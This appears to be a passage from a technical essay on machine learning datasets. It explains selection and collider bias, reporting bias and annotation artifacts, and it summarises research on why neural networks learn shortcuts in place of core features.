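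Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering did substantially better on questions about other people's beliefs when the researchers removed the options. With options, the models often jumped between possible answers, trying to justify each one. Removing the options should have lowered scores by ruling out lucky guesses, so the improvement is hard to explain unless the options had been distracting the models. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent when the options were removed.

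## How does selecting data create correlations the world lacks?

Nearly all of SNLI's labels were correct, and the clues to them came from the mix of sentences in the dataset. Selecting data can even create a correlation between two things that are unrelated outside the dataset.

Confounding is a more familiar source of misleading correlations, and small diagrams in which an arrow means "affects" show the difference. In tide ← moon → bright night, the moon is a confounder, or common cause. In academic ability → school place ← sporting ability, the school place is a collider, because both arrows point to it. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses this second example as an illustration. The two abilities are almost unrelated among children in general but strongly correlated among the pupils of a selective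 school, because a child who is poor at sport usually needed good marks to get in. Selection adds an arrow from the collider to the dataset. A researcher with data only on the pupils sees the correlation and has no other children to compare them with.

### A correlation of −0.5

Suppose authors submit 400 papers to a conference. Half are rigorous, half are surprising, and the two qualities are independent, so there are 100 papers of each combination. Reviewers accept every paper that has at least one of the qualities:

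| | Rigorous | Not rigorous |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 100 accepted | 100 accepted |
| Not surprising | 100 accepted | 100 rejected |

Only half of the accepted surprising papers are rigorous, while all of the accepted unsurprising ones are. A reader of the proceedings might conclude that surprising results come from sloppy work. Each quality now belongs to two thirds of the papers, and one third have both. The correlation is the share with both, minus the product of the separate shares, divided by the variance of either quality:

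(1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

The negative correlation is stronger when the qualities are rarer. If each quality appears in a share p of the submissions, the correlation among accepted papers is −(1 − p), or −0.9 when p is 0.1.

The pattern also helps compress the data. Stating which of the 300 accepted papers are rigorous takes about 275 bits, but only about 200 if the receiver already knows which are surprising. Next year's proceedings will show the same pattern if the reviewers keep their rule, even though the pattern is absent from the full set of submissions.

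Not all selection has this effect. Let s be the probability that a case enters the dataset. For two independent traits A and B, the odds ratio within the dataset, which equals 1 when there is no association, is

(s_both × s_neither) / (s_A only × s_B only)

At the conference, s_neither was zero, so the ratio was zero. If the reviewers had cared only about surprise, the ratio would have been 1. It exceeds 1 when having both traits raises the chance of entry by more than the product of their separate effects, so selection can create positive correlations too. Selection that depends only on a model's inputs is less harmful. If a photo collection has too many meadows, the share of meadow photos that contain cows is still right, provided nobody chose those photos because of the cows.

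### Hospital patients and COVID-19 tests

The classic account is by Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, and statisticians still call the effect Berkson's paradox. According to the website Catalog of Bias, his example was a study of whether gallbladder disease might lead to diabetes, based on hospital inpatients. Some invented figures show what goes wrong. In a city of 100,000 people, each disease affects 10 per cent, independently. Each sends a fifth of its sufferers to hospital, and other problems send 2 per cent of everyone:

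| | People | Chance of admission | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 37.3% | 373 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 21.6% | 1,944 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 9,000 | 21.6% | 1,944 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 2% | 1,620 |

In the hospital, 16 per cent of the diabetics have gallbladder disease, compared with 55 per cent of the other patients. Anyone comparing these two groups will think that the diseases protect against each other. In the whole city, 10 per cent of people have gallbladder disease, so comparing the diabetic inpatients with the city will make the diseases seem to go together.

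Death can select cases in the same way. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a claim, based on autopsy data, that people with hardened arteries had less cancer. Its author and a physician showed that different death rates alone could produce this correlation, even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living.

Griffith and colleagues found the same problem in research on COVID-19. In a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, only front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get a test. Most tested people outside the health service were therefore very ill, while tested health workers included many mild cases. In these data, working in health care appears to protect against severe disease, even if health workers' greater exposure to the virus makes their disease worse.

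Griffith and colleagues used UK Biobank, a long-running health study, to see how selective COVID-19 testing was in practice. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including medication, air pollution and ancestry. Selection alone could make any of these 811 appear related to infection among the tested participants. The figures don't show how much selection distorted any particular result, because nobody knew how many untested participants had been infected.

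In another case, users of a symptom-tracking app who took ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, were twice as likely as other users to report a probable infection. Among users who had been tested, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. The app's researchers calculated that uneven participation could explain the original result, though this does not prove that it did.

Griffith and colleagues point out that collider bias can improve predictions when the new cases go through the same selection. Like a model that relies on a shortcut, a model built on tested Londoners may work well for tested people in north-east England, if the testing rules are similar, but fail for the general population.

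### What enters a training set

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) argues that collider bias may be a widespread reason why neural networks fail on new data. In Wikipedia biographies, for example, a person's sex at birth has almost nothing to do with the year, but both have affected who became well known enough for a page (sex → recognition ← year), so the two are correlated among people who have one. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on sentences about someone being, for instance, a teenager in 1953, with the pronoun left blank. The models' predicted pronouns varied with the date across years from 1801 to 2001. This fits the selection explanation, although older texts also used "he" for people in general, which could have contributed. Cyc, a much older, hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, once made a similar mistake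 when it inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time.

Selection can also create a correlation between two variables when neither directly affects who enters the dataset. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) describes a scenario in which people enter a policing dataset partly because of their sociocultural traits and partly because police patrol their neighbourhood. Race affects the traits, and the neighbourhood affects the outcome to be predicted. Race and the outcome are therefore correlated in the dataset, although they are independent in the target population.

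In image collections, annotators often decide what to keep. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet by choosing pictures from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, based only on their captions. ImageNet's annotators had looked at the pictures, which allowed them to favour typical-looking examples. Pictures within a category were more varied in the new collection, and classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on it. Shirali and Hardt also compared versions of the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues. The versions with pictures that fewer annotators had accepted were more like the caption-based collection, as expected if the annotators' choices had made ImageNet uniform. But appearance also affected which pictures were in LAION, because its makers had used CLIP to discard pictures that did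 not match their captions.

For language models, developers often use a classifier to choose web pages. They train it to distinguish a small, trusted set of documents from ordinary web text, then keep the pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that an ideal classifier ranks a page by

p(page in trusted set) / p(page on the web)

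A page can therefore score highly because it differs from most of the web, even if it isn't typical of the trusted set. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering usually improved small models' answers to school science questions. With several trusted sets, however, it made the models worse at predicting the trusted text, sometimes worse than with no filtering. They conclude that the score mostly measures similarity of style or subject. A filter that selects for both is a collider, because a page in a casual style needs a more suitable subject to pass. Style and subject can then correlate in the filtered text even if they were independent on the web.

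Filters also affect whose language a model learns. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in twelve open collections of training text. Their classifier identified 0.18 per cent of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Thirteen of 16 automatic filters were more likely to remove documents in this variety than documents in mainstream white English.

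The remaining text was also unrepresentative. In C4, a widely used collection, about 12 per cent of the documents that the classifier picked out shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics, even after a list of banned words had removed some pages. A model trained on C4 could therefore link the dialect to song lyrics more closely than everyday speech does. The exact shares are uncertain because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked, many of which were lists of search terms or artists' names. Deas and colleagues also suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because most filters treated transcripts of conversation relatively well but few such transcripts are online.

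### What people leave unsaid

Writers select too, by choosing what is worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting gap between the world and its description reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found these counts:

| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
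| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled. In the web text, "murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed". These word frequencies are correct for the text but a poor guide to how often people do either.

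Gordon and Van Durme explain the gap partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, because they expect pencils to be yellow. They also write more about things they care about, such as the homes destroyed in a forest fire. Text can still convey common facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that glasses usually do. Gordon and Van Durme propose learning from such sentences instead of counting direct statements.

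Early language models reproduced reporting bias and sometimes made it worse. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that their colour associations for objects matched text more closely than they matched human perception. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models could overcome some of this bias. Reporting bias can also affect people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect how little sighted people say about those colours.

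*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined captions used to train models that process both images and text. It estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions in one version of the LAION dataset truly described where things were in relation to each other, and another 0.1 per cent described what was absent. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2 per cent. Captions written by GPT-4 had similar gaps.

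To check that people were leaving such details out by choice, Kamath and colleagues asked workers to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With an existing dataset's instructions, 2 per cent of captions mentioned something absent from the photograph and 2 per cent mentioned something before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for such details, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent.

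How much these gaps still limit models is less certain. Kamath and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the best already did well on some of the neglected skills. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 97.6 per cent of questions about position, but only 64.7 per cent of those about negation. Whether more data alone can remove the effects of selection is a separate question.

### Annotation as biased sampling

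*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of selection to single words. It argues that in a test of language understanding, no word should predict the label on its own, because context can always change the word's effect. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic remark. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, p(y|xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Any correlation between one word and the label is then spurious by definition.

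Their model of annotation starts with a person drawing examples from an ideal distribution that meets this condition. If an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Of the examples with "amazing", half were positive and all of those stay. The other half were negative, and a share 1 − r of those stay. The probability of a positive label given the word becomes

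(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r is 0, about 0.53 when r is 0.1, and 1 when r is 1. Both the word and the label affect inclusion (word → inclusion ← label), so inclusion is a collider. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the results of many kinds of bias, not that annotators think this way.

The number of examples does not appear in the formula so, as with the photographer's tag, collecting more data in the same way only makes the correlation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues detect it with a standard test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences go with a given label, then

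z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. They tested 28,000 words and set a strict threshold to allow for that number. With their settings, z has to exceed about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57 per cent of its occurrences go with one label, while for a word that occurs 10,000 times 36 per cent is enough.

The test flagged many more words in SNLI than earlier studies, including very common ones. "For" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a correlation with the neutral label, perhaps because workers added purposes when writing neutral sentences. These slight correlations seem to affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 with the lowest. Single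 words are unusual inputs, however, so a model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations also arise without biased annotators. In his toy example, each review has three parts, as in "the pizza / was / delicious". The sentiment depends only on the adjective and the verb phrase, which may contain a negation. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will correlate with positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review. This is a spurious correlation in the usual causal sense, and it may reverse among reviewers with other tastes.

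"Delicious" correlates with positive sentiment for a different reason. Suppose reviewers praise and complain equally often, and use a negation in 10 per cent of reviews whatever their opinion. Then 90 per cent of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive. The adjective would be uninformative only if reviewers used negation exactly half the time, which people don't do. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in real language will correlate with some label, so correlation alone cannot show which words are a problem. Identifying them requires knowing which changes to a text should leave its label the same.

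*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

Much of the original proposal still holds. A word that is spurious in Eisenstein's causal sense has to correlate with the label, so the test remains a good way to find words that might be spurious. The formula for r also describes what happens when people reject some combinations more than others. But the objection shows that not every correlation the test finds is an artifact, if "artifact" means something that annotators added.

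The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" may be a legitimate clue for someone who just wants to sort film reviews, and reject it only as evidence that a machine understands language. Their ideal distribution is a standard for testing, so it leaves out the link between "amazing" and praise that exists in real reviews. Eisenstein is right that a test of the data cannot settle whether a dataset should match that ideal or the real reviews.

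### Choosing a remedy

A correlation between a feature and a label can come from selection, from wrong labels or from a confounder, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others:

| Source | Example | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Word → inclusion ← label, as in SNLI | Collecting the missing cases, or giving rare ones more weight | Checking the labels |
| Labelling error | Annotators label bales of hay in meadows as cows | Labelling the pictures again with more care | Giving the same pictures new weights |
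| Confounding | Metal marker ← hospital → pneumonia rate | Comparing X-rays within each hospital, or equalising the rates | Adding more X-rays in the same proportions |

Comparing cases within groups removes confounding when the groups differ in a common cause of the two correlated variables. If the groups differ in a common effect, the comparison creates collider bias, as McMilin notes. Deciding whether to compare within groups therefore requires knowing which variables cause which, and the correlation alone does not show this.

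Epidemiologists correct for selection by estimating each person's chance of entering the data and giving more weight to people whose chance was low. This also requires some data on people outside the sample, and it fails for cases that had no chance of entering, such as the 100 conference papers that had neither quality.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tried a version of this on SNLI and MultiNLI in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability of each label from the hypothesis alone, then weighted every pair by roughly 1/P(label | hypothesis). A contradiction containing "sleeping" whose label has an estimated probability of 0.88 gets a weight of about 1.1, while a neutral pair whose label has a probability of 0.06 gets almost 17. They smoothed the estimates because small errors in low probabilities change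 the weights a lot.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on JOCI, a dataset whose makers paired sentences automatically before people labelled them. The clues from MultiNLI were misleading there, and with moderate smoothing the weights raised accuracy from 41.2 to 48.6 per cent. On MultiNLI's own matched pairs, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 66.7 per cent. On SICK, the clues still had some predictive value. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such patterns should be absent from the data or are partly natural, and weighting treats natural and artificial patterns alike. It would also remove background knowledge, such as the fact that experts are sentient, if a classifier could use that knowledge to guess the label.

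## Why do learners prefer shortcuts?

A dataset that contains a shortcut usually contains the core feature too, so a learner could use either. Code length suggests one reason why learners often use the shortcut. In the horse example, suppose the receiver can already detect tags, so that stating the tag rule takes only 50 bits, while a rule for recognising the shape of a horse takes 5,000. The tag rule leaves 0.469 bits to send per label, as before, and the more accurate shape rule leaves 0.05. For N labels, the two-part codes have these lengths:

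Tag: 50 + 0.469N

Shape: 5,000 + 0.05N

The shape rule takes 4,950 more bits to state and saves 0.419 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total only after 4,950/0.419, or about 11,800, labels. A sender can also use both rules. If their errors are independent, that leaves 0.036 bits per label:

| Labels | Tag | Shape | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 | 5,050 | 5,086 |
| 10,000 | 4,740 | 5,500 | 5,410 |
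| 20,000 | 9,430 | 6,000 | 5,770 |
| 100,000 | 46,950 | 10,000 | 8,650 |

A learner that can use only one rule switches from tag to shape at 11,800 labels. One that can combine both rules adds shape slightly earlier, at about 11,500 labels, and never drops the tag.

The calculation assumes that all the labels come from the same source, that the number of bits needed to state a rule stays fixed as the data grow, and that the learner finds the shortest message. It also assumes that the tag predicts the recorded labels less well than shape does. If the tag left 0.05 bits per label, as shape does, its code would stay 4,950 bits shorter however many labels the company collected, and if it left less, the gap would grow. In the COVID-19 datasets with separate sources for positive and negative X-rays, the shortcut predicted the labels at least as well as the core rule. Annotators' mistakes can have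 the same effect when they follow the shortcut, because the core rule then disagrees with the recorded labels.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on small neural networks. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many.

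To predict when the networks would switch rules, the researchers estimated each rule's complexity with a prequential code. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits the networks needed before they had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicted a sudden switch because each of its candidate rules used only one feature, but the networks switched gradually.

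The simplicity estimates came from training the same kind of network, so the agreement does not show that networks favour rules that are simple by some neutral standard. Networks only approximate the shortest code, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that their bias towards compressible functions usefully stands in for a universal preference for simplicity.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

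In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. A single threshold on a simple feature separates the classes, while a more complex feature places them in five alternating bands, which take four thresholds to separate. Their dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

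The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling its values lowered their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 others had no effect. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature. Four standard image networks showed the same behaviour on pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. They relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on those photographs alone.

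In another experiment, the simple feature allowed only 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the others, now with seven bands, allowed 100 per cent. The networks still did not use the bands and got about 95 per cent of the test examples right, so the bias reduced accuracy even on held-out data. The simple feature was uninformative for one example in ten, which left an average of 0.1 bits per label to encode. Given enough training examples, a learner that found the shortest code would therefore have switched to a banded feature. Shah and colleagues did not measure how many bits it takes to describe a banded feature, so it is unclear whether their networks had enough examples for that switch.

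Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also found networks relying on the less predictive of two features. One was a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The other required computing an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The XOR feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the networks relied more on the easier weighted sum even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time. The weighted sum may still have given a shorter description of the labels overall. Using the XOR feature would have shortened the encoding by 0.25 bits per label, or about 65 bits over the 256 training examples, but describing the feature itself might have taken more extra bits than that.

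Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the right label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A simple classifier could identify all three features from the internal activity of untrained networks, most accurately for colour and least accurately for texture. The preference was therefore partly present before the networks were trained on any labels.

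### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values. Even an ideal classifier might use the shortcut to some extent, so they defined shortcut bias as relying on it more than the ideal classifier does. Networks showed this bias when the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and its values were 64 times as large, and deeper networks showed more of it.

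Size had a similar effect in pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger object, even if its colour was the less reliable indicator. This may help to explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, removing parts of the background, or its colour, made networks better at recognising birds against the less common background.

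Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the factor that multiplies a feature, and μ the distance from each class's average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A larger μ means higher predictivity. They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their values of a. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, sensitivity is greater for the feature with the larger product:

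a × μ

A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85 per cent to 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has the larger product once its multiplier is about 24 per cent higher. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the proof shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

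### Shortcuts despite a perfect core feature

In the cases so far, the shortcut is easier for the network to learn. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a task in which it seems to be no easier. Each example had 300 inputs. One was equal to the label, which was 1 or −1, so a linear model needed only that input to predict the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, had the same sign as the label 90 per cent of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were noise.

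After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. But when the researchers reversed the shortcut, so that it matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, accuracy fell below 40 per cent. The model had used the shortcut to classify most of the training examples and had used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

Ordinary code length cannot explain this choice, because both rules use one input and only the shortcut has exceptions to list. Puli and colleagues attribute the choice to standard training, which makes a linear model approach the maximum-margin solution. An example's margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, up to a constant factor. The maximum-margin solution has the smallest weights of any model that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large,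 a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Small weights on many noise inputs can then correct the exceptions, because their contributions add up for the memorised examples and mostly cancel out for the rest. Puli and colleagues proved that this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when there are few exceptions, many noise inputs and a large enough difference in scale.

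This is consistent with the proof that linear networks are unbiased, because that proof concerns the whole data distribution and has no noise inputs, so the network has no finite set of exceptions to memorise.

Puli and colleagues proposed penalising large margins, which encourages similar margins for all examples. They tested four versions of the penalty on three datasets and measured each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, this accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent with standard training to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent with the penalties. The training objective therefore contributes to shortcut learning but does not fully explain it.

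### Learning speed and clusters of examples

Two papers from 2026 analyse how shortcuts develop during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) considers inputs made up of d values, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is informative alone. The third value matches the label in all but a small share ε of the examples, and the remaining values are noise. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units trains on new examples at every step.

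Their theorem requires ε to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, along with conditions on the network's size, starting weights and training settings. The network trains for about as long as it would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut. With high probability, its accuracy by then is close to 100 per cent on examples that follow the shortcut and close to zero on the exceptions.

In the proof, the shortcut's weights soon begin to grow exponentially because the shortcut is the only single input that correlates with the label. The weights for the XOR rule could grow at a similar rate, but their first updates are much smaller. Under the loss, an example with margin γ changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^γ). This factor is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.007 for a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has produced large margins for nearly all the examples, those examples hardly affect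 the weights. The exceptions still affect the weights strongly, but they are too rare to teach the network XOR in the time available.

The theorem does not cover a fixed share of exceptions. In simulations, networks did learn the XOR rule when exceptions were common enough, though some hidden units went on using the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified model with a single hidden unit. After the shortcut has stabilised, the XOR weights in this model grow at the rate

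2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This is 0.40 when 10 per cent of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1 per cent are. In this model, rarer exceptions delay learning of the core feature but do not prevent it.

A learner that found the shortest code would switch from the shortcut to the XOR rule much sooner. With 100 inputs, naming the shortcut takes 6.6 bits, and naming the pair of inputs for the XOR rule takes 12.3. If 10 per cent of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut, the XOR rule gives a shorter total code after about a dozen labels. In a simulation with these values, the network's XOR weights stayed small even with 5,000 new examples at every step. XOR is hard to learn by gradually adjusting a network's weights, even though the rule is easy to state in words.

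*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so what the network learns splits into separate components, called eigenfunctions. Each component's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

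Lim and colleagues studied linear networks trained on data that form clusters, most of them in line with the shortcut. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, as seen from the origin. For a cluster that contains a share π of the data, with its centre at distance m and an average variance V within clusters, their results become:

Eigenvalue = πm² + V

Final weight = πm / (πm² + V)

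Suppose one cluster that follows the shortcut contains 45 per cent of the data and a cluster of exceptions contains 5 per cent, with m = 1 and a variance within each cluster of V = 0.05. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network learns the first component five times as fast. The imbalance remains after training, with final weights of 0.9 and 0.5. If V is only 0.001, the final weights are 0.998 and 0.980, and the imbalance almost disappears. In this model, the lasting bias therefore depends on how widely examples vary within each cluster.

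The formula for the final weights assumes that training minimises the squared error. Lim and colleagues also proved that a very strong penalty on large outputs, one of the methods that Puli and colleagues tested, leads to the same class boundary as squared error. They conclude that the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. If one input equals the label, a linear model can give every example the same margin by using only that input. No such input exists when examples vary within clusters, so the model has to compromise, and larger clusters have more influence on the best compromise.

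Lim and colleagues proved their theorems only for linear networks and idealised clusters, but they also tested a standard image network on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The labels a shortcut would give matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. This agrees with the theory, although the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

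### Does simplicity bias explain why networks work?

Many researchers think neural networks succeed because of simplicity bias, so it may seem odd to blame the same bias for shortcuts. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the puzzle behind this view. Large networks can fit a collection of pictures almost perfectly even when the labels are random, so they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Yet when trained on the real labels, the same networks also do well on new pictures. A popular explanation is that many rules fit the training data and training tends to find a simple one.

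But "new pictures" here means pictures from the same source, where the tag rule also succeeds. As Yang, Li and colleagues note, at most 2^k rules can be described in k bits or fewer, so a short rule is unlikely to fit many labels by luck. A bias towards short rules therefore protects against patterns that arise by chance, but not those created by how the data was collected.

Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether simplicity explains even ordinary generalisation. The classical theorems require a limit on the size or flexibility of the set of rules a learner can choose from, but each rule can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, someone could list 1,000 complicated rules before seeing any data and give each a ten-bit name. The guarantee for a ten-bit rule would then apply to all of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links a single model's simplicity to good predictions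 independently of the language used to describe the model.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already strongly favors algorithmic simplicity. The linear task of Puli and colleagues shows how far small weights and short descriptions can diverge in a particular case. Multiplying one input by ten hardly changes the shortest description of any rule, but it can change which rule has the smallest weights.

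This criticism weakens the claim that simple rules are generally more likely to be true. It has little effect on the code-length account of shortcuts, which only requires that some rules have shorter codes than others for a given learner.

### When more data helps

A bias towards short rules can also lead a network to rely on the core feature. In a second version of the digit task, Marty and colleagues made shape predict the label correctly only 85 per cent of the time and added a pattern of pixels, called a watermark, along the edge of each picture. The watermark showed which of two colour codes applied, so watermark and colour together gave the label exactly, but a network had to memorise 100 watermarks to use them. The networks relied on shape when trained on medium-sized datasets and switched to the watermarks when trained on large ones. Increasing the number of watermarks delayed the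 switch.

For a learner that uses one rule at a time, code length gives four cases:

| Collection pattern, compared with the core rule | Less accurate on the recorded labels | More accurate on the recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter to state | Shortcut with little data, core rule with more | Shortcut with any amount of data |
| Longer to state | Core rule with any amount of data | Core rule with little data, collection pattern with more |

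More data from the same source therefore helps in one case and hurts in another. Changing the mix of sources can help in more cases, because it changes how accurate the collection pattern is. If the company added enough other photographers that the tag was right for only 75 per cent of the horse pictures, the learner would switch to shape after about 6,500 labels instead of 11,800.

Earlier training can also change how many bits a rule takes to state. If the network had already learned about shapes from other pictures, so that the horse rule took only 500 more bits to state, it would switch to that rule after about 1,100 labels. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining on varied data makes networks more robust. But pretraining can also reduce the bits needed to state complex collection patterns, and a network that already recognises watermarks would need fewer examples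 to start relying on them.

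## Does training on web-scale data remove artifacts?

Large models may be less prone to shortcuts because they train on the web, which has more sources than any single collection, and adding sources can make a shortcut less reliable. For example, one photographer prints a name tag on horse pictures and most others don't, but horses have the same shape in everyone's pictures. If developers pool enough independent sources, each artifact should become a weak clue, and the core feature should stay as reliable as before.

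### Ten sources

Suppose a company pools equal numbers of photographs from ten sources, and half the pictures in each source show a horse. In the first source, the tag agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, as before. In the other nine, half the pictures carry a tag, whatever they show. A rule that relies on the tag everywhere is right for this share of the pooled pictures:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

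By the entropy formula, the tag now saves about 0.005 bits per label, less than a hundredth of the 0.531 bits it saves in the first source alone.

This dilution works only if the model treats all ten sources alike. A model that can recognise the first source can use the tag there and ignore it elsewhere. It then saves 0.531 bits per label on a tenth of the labels, an average of 0.053, which is more than ten times what it saves by treating the sources alike. Even an imperfect detector helps. The one in the table catches 80 per cent of the first source's pictures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

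| Artifact | How the model uses it | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in one source | Everywhere | 0.005 |
| Tag in one source | Where the fallible detector flags the source | 0.033 |
| Tag in one source | Only in that source | 0.053 |
| A different cue in each source | All cues everywhere | 0.048 |
| A different cue in each source | Each cue only in its own source | 0.531 |
| The same cue in all ten sources | Everywhere | 0.531 |

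The last row is the worst case for the hopeful argument, because pooling does nothing to an artifact that all the sources share.

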